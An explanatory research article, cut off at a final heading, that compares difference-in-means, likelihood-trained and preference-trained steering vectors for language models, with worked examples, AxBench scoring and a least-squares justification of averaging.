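# Language-modelling and contrastive objectives for steering vectors: the data each needs and how they compare

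## What a steering vector is and how its effect is measured

A steering vector is a fixed vector that a researcher adds to a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, to change what it writes. The model's weights stay frozen, so removing the vector restores the original model exactly. People use steering vectors to make a model mention a topic, adopt a tone or drop a habit. Older methods for doing this are prompting, which puts an instruction into the input, and fine-tuning, which changes the weights. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual argument for steering vectors, which is that prompts are brittle and laborious to write, while fine-tuning is expensive and changes the weights in ways that are hard to interpret.

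Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. That vector passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in the models discussed here. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, and the running total is the token's residual stream. The attention heads in each layer also bring in information from the streams of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the latest token into a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call this left-to-right, or autoregressive, language modelling in *Speech and Language Processing*.

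Steering changes the residual stream at one chosen layer. In the notation of Bao and colleagues, the simplest intervention is

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

where $h$ is the residual stream of one token at that layer, $v$ is the steering vector, and $\alpha$ is the steering factor, a single number that sets the strength. In a model with two billion parameters, $h$ and $v$ each have roughly 2,000 entries. Traditionally the same $\alpha v$ goes onto every token, both the tokens of the prompt and those the model has just written, and all later layers then read the altered stream. A negative factor pushes the opposite way and can suppress a concept.

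The value of $\alpha$ means little by itself, because the layers above receive only the product $\alpha v$. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that their trained vectors had lengths of about 20 to 30. They tried factors from 2 to 50 on Google's Gemma-2 models and from 20 to 400 on the larger Gemma-3 models, so a factor that is strong for Gemma-2, such as 20, was the weakest they tried on Gemma-3.

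### The Golden Gate Bridge as an example

One possible goal of steering is to make a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge whatever the question, while still answering the question. This example comes from a 24-hour demonstration that Anthropic ran in 2024. *Golden Gate Claude* explains that Anthropic's researchers had found a combination of neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet that activates on mentions and pictures of the bridge, and that they could turn its strength up or down. They found it with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many candidate concepts without anyone naming a concept first. The steering vectors compared here have the same goal, but they start from a named concept and example texts.

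In *Golden Gate Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison asked the altered model to suggest names for a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", which it justified by the bird's striking orange colour. This is a success because the answer both refers to the bridge and names the pelican. Bao and colleagues list two common ways to fail. The concept may be missing, as when the model suggests Scoop and Captain and never mentions a bridge. Or the model may ignore the question and write a paragraph about when the bridge opened. The first failure occurs when the steering factor is too small, and the second when it is too large. If the factor is somewhat larger still, the model's English also becomes ungrammatical.

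There are three main ways to get $v$ from example texts:

- A difference-in-means vector is the average activation on texts that mention the bridge minus the average activation on texts that do not.
- A likelihood-trained vector comes from gradient descent, which adjusts $v$ until the steered model gives high probability to a set of target responses that mention the bridge.
- A preference-trained vector also comes from gradient descent, but the training adjusts $v$ until the steered model favours a response with the bridge over a response without it to the same prompt.

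The literature calls two of these methods "contrastive", in different senses. Difference-in-means vectors are computed without training, by running two sets of texts through the model, recording the residual stream and subtracting one set's mean activation from the other's. (One version of this method is called contrastive activation addition.) Preference objectives instead train the vector to minimise a loss that compares the likelihoods of two responses. A paper that calls its steering vectors contrastive may mean either method, and the two need different data and different amounts of computing. The plain language-modelling objective is not contrastive in either sense, since it only trains the vector to make the target response more probable.

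### Scoring a given text and writing a new one

Both kinds of training depend on the probability that a model assigns to a whole response. A model only ever gives probabilities for the next token, so the probability of a response is a product with one term per token. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the log-likelihood:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

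Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $k$ tokens, and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the response before token $i$. The sum is zero or negative, and it is closer to zero for more probable responses.

Suppose a response consists of the tokens "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge", and the unsteered model gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.9 and 0.95 after the pelican question. With natural logarithms, the log-likelihood is −4.61 − 0.11 − 0.05, or about −4.76. The first token accounts for nearly all of this total, because the model is very likely to continue with "Gate" and "Bridge" after "Golden". A vector that raised the first probability to 0.2 and left the others unchanged would bring the total to about −1.77.

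The 0.9 for "Gate" assumes that the previous token was "Golden". That assumption always holds when a researcher scores a given text, because the model receives the text's actual earlier tokens at each position, regardless of what it would have written itself. This is called teacher forcing. It takes little compute, since one pass through the model scores every token of the response, and it gives a smooth quantity that gradient descent can improve. Wu, Yu and colleagues describe the language-modelling objective as minimising the loss on the target response with teacher forcing while the intervention is active.

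In free generation, the model samples each token and reads it back as input before sampling the next, with $\alpha v$ applied at every step. A high probability for "Gate" after "Golden" makes no difference if the model never writes "Golden". If the vector makes the model write something odd early on, the model has to continue from text unlike anything in the target responses. So a vector can give the target responses a high log-likelihood and still produce poor text. People who use steering vectors to change a model's writing want them to work in free generation, and the most widely used benchmark tests them there.

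### How AxBench scores a method

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that make a model express a concept, including steering vectors, fine-tuning and plain prompting. It covers the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models with two and nine billion parameters, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. Each concept is a short description, such as "terms related to online gambling and casinos". For each concept, a method gets a small training set written by a language model and produces one vector, one prompt or one set of weight changes.

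The test then draws ten instructions for that concept from AlpacaEval, a public collection of requests of the kind people put to chatbots. Most have nothing to do with the concept, which is the point. The steered model answers each instruction at each of 14 steering factors, in at most 128 tokens, for a total of 140 answers per concept. A second language model, the judge, gives every answer three scores, each 0, 1 or 2:

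- The concept score rates how clearly the answer expresses the concept.
- The instruction score rates how far the answer relates to the instruction.
- The fluency score rates how well the text reads.

The harmonic mean of the three is the overall steering score. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, write it out for a single response, with $C$, $I$ and $F$ for concept, instruction and fluency:

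$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

and $O = 0$ if any of the three is zero. For scores of (2, 1, 2) the denominator is 1/2 + 1 + 1/2 = 2, and the result is 3/2 = 1.5. For a concept score of 0 the result is 0, however relevant and fluent the answer. Some invented answers to the pelican question show how this differs from an ordinary average:

| Answer to the pelican question | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Overall steering score |
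|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Golden Gate", for the bird's colour | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mostly about the bridge, with a passing nod to pelicans | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Good names, no bridge | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| A history of the bridge, no names | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |

On most questions, a vector with no effect would score 0 under the harmonic mean but 1.33 under an ordinary mean, because the unsteered model already writes fluent and relevant answers.

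A single answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. A method's score is an average over many answers, so 0.6 might mean that 30% of the answers scored 2 and the rest 0, or that 60% scored 1 and the rest 0. The harmonic mean is calculated for each answer before averaging, and this order affects the result. If a vector produces good names without the bridge half the time and bridge history without names the other half, its average scores are 1 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency. The harmonic mean of those averages is 1.2, but the overall steering score is 0 because every answer scores 0 on either concept or instruction.

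AxBench chooses a steering factor for each concept by splitting the ten instructions into two halves. It picks the factor with the best average score on five of them and reports the score at that factor on the other five. Because the averages for the 14 factors are noisy, the highest is probably inflated by luck, and scoring on fresh instructions corrects for that. The published figure for one method at one layer is based on 2,500 answers, five for each of 500 concepts.

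This procedure can make methods look better than they are because it scores each vector at its own best factor. A vector that works at only one factor can therefore tie with one that works across a wide range. Bao and colleagues also criticize the search for the best factor because it requires hundreds of sampled answers per vector and the results are sensitive to the factor. Yang and colleagues instead choose one factor per method for all concepts. They choose it using the same prompts they then score, and acknowledge that this may somewhat inflate their figures.

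### What a judge model's score can miss

For the instruction score, AxBench's judge is prompted to rate whether the answer relates to the instruction, not whether it is correct. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model steered towards the Golden Gate Bridge could reply fluently that it is Sydney, compare Sydney's harbour bridge to the Golden Gate, and earn full marks on all three scores. Yang and colleagues object more broadly that AxBench checks for side effects only through instruction following and fluency. A vector could damage the model's arithmetic, or its refusal of dangerous requests, without changing the overall steering score.

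Scoring answers one at a time misses repetition across them. If the concept is animals and the vector makes every answer mention a dog, each answer correctly gets a 2. *MAxBench* (2026) therefore keeps the three AxBench scores and adds a measure of diversity across answers.

Response length can also distort the scores. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that vectors trained without the token that ends a response got high scores, and they suspect that judge models prefer longer answers. When they prompted models to express a concept, scores rose with the permitted length in almost every model. They set the limit at 768 tokens for Gemma-3 but kept 128 for Gemma-2, so scores from the two set-ups are not comparable. When the steering factor was far too high, preference-trained vectors tended to produce coherent sentence fragments, while likelihood-trained vectors tended to produce repeated words and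 scraps of punctuation. The judge's fluency scores followed similar trends for both, even though the difference is obvious to a reader.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), a separate benchmark, reports a correlation of 0.87 between its judge model and human ratings on 432 answers. This comparison covered only concept scores, and agreement was highest where the concept was most specific. Even strong agreement cannot reveal that a question was too narrow, because the human raters answer the same question.

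*MetaSteer* (2026) raises a different concern, that in steering research the same model often writes the training texts and grades the results. GPT-4o-mini does both in AxBench. A trained vector learns to imitate how GPT-4o-mini works a concept into an answer, and GPT-4o-mini then grades the imitation. This could favour trained vectors over methods that never fit those texts word by word. *MetaSteer* found agreement of about 0.70 between GPT-4o-mini and a human, but it used one rater and 50 outputs, which is too little data to settle whether the grading is biased.

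The scores are also somewhat noisy. When Wu, Yu and colleagues repeated identical runs three times on a small development set, the best scores differed by up to 0.05. Averages over 500 concepts should vary less, but on small sets of concepts, a gap of a few hundredths between two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

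## The case for averaging activations

Difference-in-means is the simplest of the three methods, since it takes only two averages and a subtraction. As a formula, the steering vector is

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} h(x)$$

Here $D_+$ is the set of texts with the concept, $D_-$ is the set of texts without it, and $h(x)$ is the residual stream at the chosen layer when the model processes text $x$. The residual stream has a value at every token, so the researcher also has to choose which tokens to use. Common choices are to take the value at the last token or to average over all tokens of a response.

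For the Golden Gate Bridge, $D_+$ could be 50 answers that mention the bridge and $D_-$ could be 50 answers that do not. Both sets consist of English answers to ordinary questions, so what the model computes about English or answering questions contributes to both averages and cancels. Ideally, only the bridge is left, but the sets often differ in other ways too. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared words, answer format and task framing, and any of these can end up in the vector. If the bridge answers happened to be longer, the vector might also make the model's answers longer.

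### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) described an early version of the method, which they called activation addition. They computed each vector from only two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They padded the shorter prompt to the same number of tokens as the longer one, ran both through the model, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They then multiplied the difference by a steering factor and added it to the activations of a user's prompt. In GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, a vector for weddings raised the share of completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90% when added at the best layer.

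With a single pair of prompts, accidental differences between the two can't be averaged out. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, objected that activation addition did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts. Their alternative, contrastive activation addition, averages the difference in activations over 290 to 1,000 pairs per behaviour, and "contrastive" refers to this difference.

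Each pair starts from a multiple-choice question with two answers, one of which shows the behaviour. In one question for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction and change), the model is told that its developers want it to use more slang and is asked for its consent. Answer A consents and answer B refuses. The researchers append "A" to one copy of the question and "B" to the other, and record the residual stream at that letter. The two copies are identical up to the letter, so the question's wording can't cause a difference between the activations. The choice of letter can cause one, but this effect averages out if the behaviour falls on A about as often as on B.

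A single letter carries enough information to build a vector for corrigibility, apparently because the activation at that letter reflects the position the model is about to defend. When Panickssery and colleagues let the model continue after the letter, it typically justified the answer it had supposedly chosen.

They added the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt and tested it on 50 new questions per behaviour. In Llama 2 13B Chat, a steering factor of 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and a factor of −1 lowered it to 0.45. For hallucination, a factor of 1 raised the probability from 0.54 to 0.78, and a factor of −1 lowered it to 0.42. The sycophancy vector had the opposite of its intended effect on this test, lowering the probability from 0.63 to 0.60 when added.

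The new questions had the same format as those used to build the vectors, so this is an easy test. Panickssery and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate free-form answers from the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat for each behaviour, on a scale up to 10. The corrigibility vector raised the average corrigibility rating from 2.82 to 4.70, while the refusal vector left the average refusal rating at 4.62.

### A least-squares justification

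Averaging looks like a rough shortcut, but it is the exact solution to a natural problem. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, consider pairs of activations, $h_+$ from a response with the behaviour and $h_-$ from a response without it. They look for the one vector $v$ that moves the negative activations as close as possible to their positive partners, measured by the expected squared distance:

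$$L(v) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_+ - h_- - v \rVert^2$$

Im and Li prove that $L$ has its minimum at the mean difference, $v = \mathbb{E}[h_+ - h_-]$. The gradient of $L$ is $2v - 2\,\mathbb{E}[h_+ - h_-]$, which is zero only at the mean difference. Since $L$ is convex, this point is the minimum.

Another proof also shows how much error remains. Write $d = h_+ - h_-$ for the difference within a pair and $m = \mathbb{E}[d]$ for its mean, and assume that $d$ has finite variance. Then $d - v = (d - m) + (m - v)$, and expanding the square gives

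$$L(v) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert d - m \rVert^2 + \lVert m - v \rVert^2$$

The cross term, $2(m - v)\cdot\mathbb{E}[d - m]$, vanishes because $d - m$ averages to zero. The first term on the right measures how much the required shift varies from pair to pair. It does not depend on $v$, so no fixed vector can reduce it. The second term is zero exactly when $v = m$.

A toy example with two activation coordinates makes this concrete. Suppose that there are two questions:

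| | Without the concept | With the concept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (1, −1) | (4, 1) | (3, 2) |
| Question 2 | (−1, 1) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Mean | (0, 0) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |

The difference-in-means vector is (3, 1). Adding it to the activations without the concept gives (4, 0) and (2, 2), each a distance of 1 from its target, so the average squared error is 1. With the vector (3, 0) the error would be 2, and with no vector it would be 11.

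The calculation uses only activations at one layer, not the text the model writes, and later layers may respond very differently to the two coordinates. If the second coordinate had no effect on those layers, (3, 0) would produce exactly the same text as (3, 1) despite its larger error. If the second coordinate determined whether the model mentions the concept, (0, 3) might steer better than either, even though its squared error of 14 is worse than that of adding nothing. The theorem shows that averaging is the best way to match activations, but it would take a further argument to show that matching activations is the best way to change text.

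A post by the research group EleutherAI partly justifies averaging. It assumes that the model has its own version of the concept, computed from an activation $h$ as $\beta \cdot h + \alpha$, with $\beta$ unknown. Adding a vector $u$ to the activation changes this value by $\beta \cdot u$, which should be positive to steer towards the concept. The researcher only has labelled texts, and the labels may not match the model's version exactly. EleutherAI proves that if the model's value predicts the labels better than a constant guess would, then $\beta \cdot v > 0$ for the difference-in-means vector $v$, so adding $v$ always increases the value.

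No other direction has this guarantee. In the toy example, $\beta$ could be (−1, 4), since its product with (3, 1) is −3 + 4 = 1. Pushing along (1, 0) would then lower the reading by 1 instead of raising it. But the guarantee covers only the sign of the change, which could be tiny, and it depends on the model reading the concept linearly. It supports averaging when nothing is known about $\beta$, but training a vector through the model's outputs provides information about $\beta$.

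### Principal components and classifiers

Im and Li compare difference-in-means with three other methods that compute a steering vector from the same activations. Two use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. One applies PCA to the differences between paired activations, and the other to the activations themselves. The third trains a linear classifier to separate positive from negative activations and uses its weights as the steering vector.

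They tested all four on Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13, with seven behaviours that included corrigibility, refusal and wealth seeking. In the multiple-choice test they picked each vector's steering factor on validation questions, from six values between 0.5 and 3, and measured the probability of the matching answer on held-out questions. They repeated this with negative factors, where a lower probability is better. For free-form answers they used factors of 1 and −1, and GPT-4 rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour. The results, averaged over the seven behaviours, are as follows:

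| Vector | Probability of matching answer, positive factor | Same, negative factor | Gap in free-form ratings between factors 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 71.1% | 22.6% | 1.09 |
| PCA of differences | 53.0% | 41.5% | −0.05 |
| PCA of activations | 53.0% | 44.8% | 0.24 |
| Classifier | 56.2% | 33.1% | 1.65 |

On multiple-choice questions, difference-in-means had the best probability for all seven behaviours in both directions. Some of that lead probably comes from vector length. The PCA vectors have length 1 by construction, and Im and Li found that the classifier vector for corrigibility pointed in a similar direction to the mean difference but was much shorter. With the factor capped at 3, a short vector may never change the activations enough.

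The free-form results are less favourable to averaging. Difference-in-means had the largest gap for four behaviours and the classifier for three, but the classifier led by wider margins. For corrigibility, the classifier's gap was 7.58 points, against 2.28 for difference-in-means. Im and Li conclude that averaging is the best method overall. On this one model from 2023, their data support that conclusion for multiple choice but don't settle whether averaging is better than classifiers for free-form text.

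Im and Li also looked separately at questions where the unsteered model already favoured the matching answer. On these questions, the difference-in-means vector lowered the probability of that answer for every behaviour, by 27 percentage points on average, while the classifier vector raised it by about 8. The least-squares objective helps explain the drop, because it measures only how well the vector moves negative activations to where the positive ones are, and doesn't constrain where positive activations end up when the vector is added to them.

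The PCA results are weak for a different reason. PCA normally subtracts the mean before looking for variation, and here the mean is the shift that the researcher wants. The two differences in the toy example, (3, 2) and (3, 0), vary only in the second coordinate, so their first principal component is (0, 1), about 72 degrees away from their mean, (3, 1). Im and Li found a similar result in real activations for corrigibility, where the PCA direction was nearly perpendicular to the one separating positive from negative activations.

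Not every version of PCA has this problem. *Dialz*, a Python toolkit for steering vectors, offers both methods and uses PCA by default. The PCA formula in its paper (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025) does not subtract the mean. On the toy example, it gives a direction of about (3, 1.1), close to the difference-in-means vector.

Classifiers are more closely related to averaging than they look. Im and Li show that if the classifier's weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent gives

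$$w = \frac{\eta}{4N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_{+,i} - h_{-,i}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $N$ the number of pairs. This is the difference-in-means vector at a different length. Later steps can rotate it, because the classifier's task is to sort the activations correctly.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why this rotation can be unhelpful for steering. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not perpendicular to it. Variation in the unrelated feature then makes true and false statements harder to separate along the truth direction. A classifier tilts away from the truth direction to reduce this interference, so it separates the statements better but no longer points along the truth direction. The mean difference stays on the truth direction as long as the unrelated feature is equally common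 in both sets.

In their experiments on true and false statements, difference-in-means classified about as accurately as logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, and intervening along its direction changed the model's output more. *MURANO* (2026), which describes a software library for such experiments, reproduces one of these interventions on a Llama 2 model. The score is 0 if the intervention has no effect and 1 if the model treats the altered statements just like statements with the opposite truth value. Adding the vector to false statements scored 0.88 and subtracting it from true ones scored 0.98, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 in the original experiments.

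How much the two directions differ depends on the concept. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For compassion, the average similarity was 0.99 on a Llama model and 0.98 on a Qwen model, so the choice of method hardly affects the direction. For honesty, it was 0.94 on Llama but 0.80 on Qwen, where the positive and negative activations overlapped more. The paper suggests that the classifier may be preferable in harder cases like this, which conflicts with Marks and Tegmark's argument.

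### What the method costs

Computing a difference-in-means vector takes only forward passes, so it needs less memory than gradient descent. There is also no learning rate to set and no risk of stopping training too early or too late. Panickssery and colleagues produced each vector in about five minutes on one GPU, while fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples took them ten minutes on two. Both take little time, so the saving matters most to someone who needs vectors for hundreds of concepts.

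Choosing the layer and the steering factor can take much longer than computing the vector. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tried 22 layers with five factors each, or 110 steered runs for every behaviour and model. Trained vectors need a similar search, so this is no argument against averaging in particular. But the activations that produce a difference-in-means vector can also narrow the search. Hundia and colleagues project them onto the line through the two means and compute the discriminability index,

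$$d' = \frac{\lvert \text{mean}(P_+) - \text{mean}(P_-) \rvert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{var}(P_+) + \text{var}(P_-)\right)}}$$

where $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the positions of the positive and negative activations along the line. A high value means that the two groups are far apart relative to their spread. In the toy example it is about 3.9.

Hundia and colleagues then steered only at the three layers with the highest $d'$, which took 15 runs. On multiple-choice questions, this recovered a median of 97% of the full search's improvement. Steering only at the layer with the highest $d'$ took five runs and recovered 83%. In free-form generation, the top three layers recovered a median of 90% to 100%, depending on which tokens supplied the activations. A researcher can therefore skip most of the layer search without computing anything new.

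### Use in recent research

Researchers still use difference-in-means by default in many studies. Hundia and colleagues chose it for its "simplicity and prevalence". *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes it as a commonly used lightweight technique and builds its vectors from 50 positive and 50 negative samples. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) studies why some behaviours are easier to steer than others, and uses contrastive activation addition for every dataset. Because these papers are mostly about steering in general and use the method as a convenient standard, their choice is evidence that it is easy and familiar, but only weak evidence that it steers best.

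Other studies average activations where matched pairs would be hard to write. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) wanted to control how often a reasoning model abandons one approach and tries another, which they call backtracking. They had GPT-4o label the sentences in 500 reasoning chains, averaged the activations around the backtracking sentences, and subtracted the average over the full dataset. The model backtracked more on new tasks when they added the resulting vector, and less when they subtracted it.

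Subtracting the overall mean gives a steering vector in the same direction as the usual one, $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the mean activations with and without the behaviour. If a fraction $p$ of the recorded activations show the behaviour, the overall mean is $p\mu_+ + (1-p)\mu_-$. Subtracting this from $\mu_+$ leaves $(1-p)(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, which is shorter than the usual vector, but a larger steering factor makes up for the difference.

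*Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) applies a similar idea to 11 languages, subtracting the mean activation of all the other languages from that of the target language. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) contrasts a model's activations on prompts where its response went off course with its activations on the other prompts. It uses only 100 prompts, some to build the vector and the rest to test it. In both cases the researchers could use text they already had instead of writing an ideal response for the model to imitate.

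### Using the same vector to detect a concept

A difference-in-means vector can also measure how much of a concept is present in a text. The usual method is to take the dot product of the vector with the residual stream at each token, which is large and positive when the activation points the same way as the vector. Panickssery and colleagues tried this with their vector for myopia (a preference for immediate rewards) on an answer about whether to have a small cake now or a larger one later. Words about having the small cake now scored positive, and words about choosing the larger one later scored negative.

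AxBench tests detection as well as steering. It measures detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Difference-in-means involves no training, but it detected concepts better than the likelihood-trained vector, with a mean AUROC of 0.942 against 0.912.

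In AxBench, difference-in-means was among the best methods at detecting concepts, but prompting and fine-tuning both beat it at making the model express them. The toy example suggests how this can happen. If the later layers ignored the second coordinate, it could still help a detector tell the two sets of texts apart, but pushing the activations along it would not change the output. Averaging picks a direction based on how the activations differ, regardless of whether the later layers use it, so the result can detect a concept well and still steer poorly.

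## The case for fitting the vector to target responses

Unlike averaging, the language-modelling objective takes the later layers into account, because it trains the vector through them. It looks for the vector that makes a set of target responses as probable as possible under the steered model:

$$\min_v \; -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i};\; h \leftarrow h + v)$$

The outer sum runs over pairs of a prompt $x$ and a target response $y$. The inner sum is the log-likelihood of the response, as before, but computed with $v$ added to the model's residual stream.

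In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues call the result a supervised steering vector (SSV). Their printed equation lacks the minus sign, so taken literally it would find the vector that makes the target responses least probable, but their description of the method makes clear that they maximise the probability of those responses.

### One training step

For the Golden Gate Bridge, the training data could be 50 ordinary questions, each with an answer that mentions the bridge. Answers without the bridge play no part in this objective. One training step on one question and answer goes as follows:

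1. The model processes the question and the whole target response in a single pass. At the chosen layer, the current $v$ goes onto the residual stream of every token.
2. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the response, scored with teacher forcing. The tokens of the question don't count towards it, because the goal is to change the answers.
3. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, works down from the loss through the upper layers to the chosen one. This gives a gradient at every token. Since the same $v$ went onto every token, the gradient for $v$ is the sum of these.
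4. An optimiser moves $v$ a small distance against the gradient.

Although this trains only the entries of $v$, each step needs a backward pass through every layer above the chosen one.

### What the gradient responds to

At each position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. If $z_j$ is the logit of token $j$, the loss on the correct token $y$ is

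$$-\log p(y) = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Its derivative with respect to the logits is $p_0 - e_y$, where $p_0$ lists the probabilities from the unsteered model and $e_y$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to $v$, taken at $v = 0$. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, apply the chain rule to get the gradient for one token:

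$$\nabla_v \left[-\log p(y)\right] = J^\top (p_0 - e_y)$$

Gradient descent moves $v$ the opposite way, along $J^\top(e_y - p_0)$. The difference $e_y - p_0$ is large when the model gave the correct token a low probability. In the earlier example with "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge", the entries for the correct tokens are 0.99, 0.1 and 0.05, so most of the update comes from "Golden". Tokens that the model already gave a high probability contribute little, so ordinary English has little effect on $v$ even without a second set of texts to subtract.

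The vector also picks up anything else in the target responses that the model would not have written. If all 50 answers about the bridge open with a cheerful exclamation, training will raise the probability of cheerful exclamations too. A researcher using difference-in-means can cancel this out by making the contrasting texts cheerful as well, but this isn't possible with the language-modelling objective because it uses only one set of texts.

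This method differs from averaging because its gradient depends on the matrix $J$. Suppose the target responses differ from other text along some direction $u$, but changes along $u$ do not affect the output of the layers above. Then $Ju = 0$, and the gradient has no component along $u$, because $u \cdot J^\top(p_0 - e_y) = (Ju)\cdot(p_0 - e_y) = 0$. A difference-in-means vector would include the full difference along $u$.

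Chen and colleagues work out the weighting for the case where a model steered with a known small vector $\Delta$ wrote the training text. The tokens then follow the steered model's distribution $p_\Delta$, so the average of $e_y$ is $p_\Delta$. To first order, $p_\Delta - p_0 = \Lambda J \Delta$, with $\Lambda = \mathrm{Diag}(p_0) - p_0 p_0^\top$. The average descent direction is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[J^\top \Lambda J\right]\Delta = F\Delta$$

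$F$ is the Fisher information matrix. Its eigenvalue $\lambda$ for a direction measures how strongly a move in that direction changes the model's output. The first training step multiplies each component of $\Delta$ by its $\lambda$, so it gives more weight to directions that have more effect on the text.

Further steps undo this weighting. With learning rate $\eta$, the fraction of a component recovered after $k$ steps is approximately $1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^k$. If $\eta = 1$ and two directions have $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, one step recovers all of the first component and 1% of the second, and 500 steps recover 99% of the second.

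Chen and colleagues tested this on number sequences written by a steered model, with the vector added at almost every layer. They trained a new vector to match the steered model's full probability distribution at each position. With 500 sequences and 10,000 training steps, the new vector recovered 0.99 of the original in the directions with the most effect and 0.77 in those with the least. When they instead used the ordinary language-modelling objective, which trains on the sampled tokens, the vector fell well short of the original even with tens of thousands of sequences.

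The difference comes from sampling noise, which grows as training undoes the weighting. By their formulas, training to convergence on $N$ tokens leaves an error variance of about $1/(N\lambda)$ in each direction. The direction with $\lambda = 0.01$ therefore has 100 times the error variance of the one with $\lambda = 1$, and training for longer eventually makes the vector worse. This setting is unusually hard because the original vector made the model fond of an animal that never appears in the number sequences. Answers that discuss the bridge directly should give a much clearer signal.

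### The toy example with an output

In the earlier toy example, the average activation without the concept was (0, 0) and the difference-in-means vector was (3, 1). Suppose the later layers compute the logit for mentioning the concept as $2h_2 - 4$, where $h_2$ is the activation's second coordinate. The probability of a mention is $1/(1 + e^{-\text{logit}})$, so the first coordinate has no effect on it.

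To compare directions fairly, give each vector a length of 3 and add it to the average activation:

| Vector | Logit | Probability of the concept |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 0.02 |
| Difference-in-means, scaled to (2.85, 0.95) | −2.10 | 0.11 |
| (0, 3) | 2 | 0.88 |

Likelihood training would find the better direction in its first step. At $v = 0$ the gradient of the loss is (0, −1.96), so that step moves $v$ only along the second coordinate.

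This example illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it, because the formula for the logit is an assumption. If the logit were $3h_1 + h_2 - 4$, the difference-in-means direction would be the best one. The result also depends on the vector's length being fixed. Tripling the difference-in-means vector to (9, 3) gives the same probability of 0.88, but it shifts the first coordinate by 9. That shift is harmless here, though in a real model it would probably change something else about the text.

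The loss in this example also keeps falling as the vector gets longer, so there is no best length. Real target responses limit the length because they contain many ordinary words, which become less probable if the vector is too long. Researchers often also set a maximum length or penalise long vectors.

Some evidence for the argument comes from image and video generators. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) took models that other groups had improved with reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn a higher reward. They tried to reproduce each improvement by adding fixed vectors to the original model. They computed one set of vectors as the average difference in activations between the improved model and the original. They trained the other set by gradient descent to make the original model's outputs match those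 of the improved one.

The trained vectors did better on all eight models. On a model improved at drawing legible text, the averaged vectors recovered 21.5% of the improvement and the trained ones 94.4%. Most of the difference came from the vectors' direction. The part of the trained vectors perpendicular to the averaged ones kept 96% of the trained vectors' gain, much as (0, 3) works in the toy example without using the first coordinate.

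On a model improved at matching human preferences, averaged vectors recovered 61.0% of the gain and trained vectors recovered 90.8%. The averaged vectors pointed in nearly the right direction but were too short. Scaling them to the length of the trained vectors raised their gain from 0.95 to 1.23 points, compared with 1.42 for the trained vectors.

These results support training a vector through the model's outputs. They aren't a test of the language-modelling objective, because Meral and colleagues minimised the squared difference between two models' outputs and used no target text.

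### The first steering vectors

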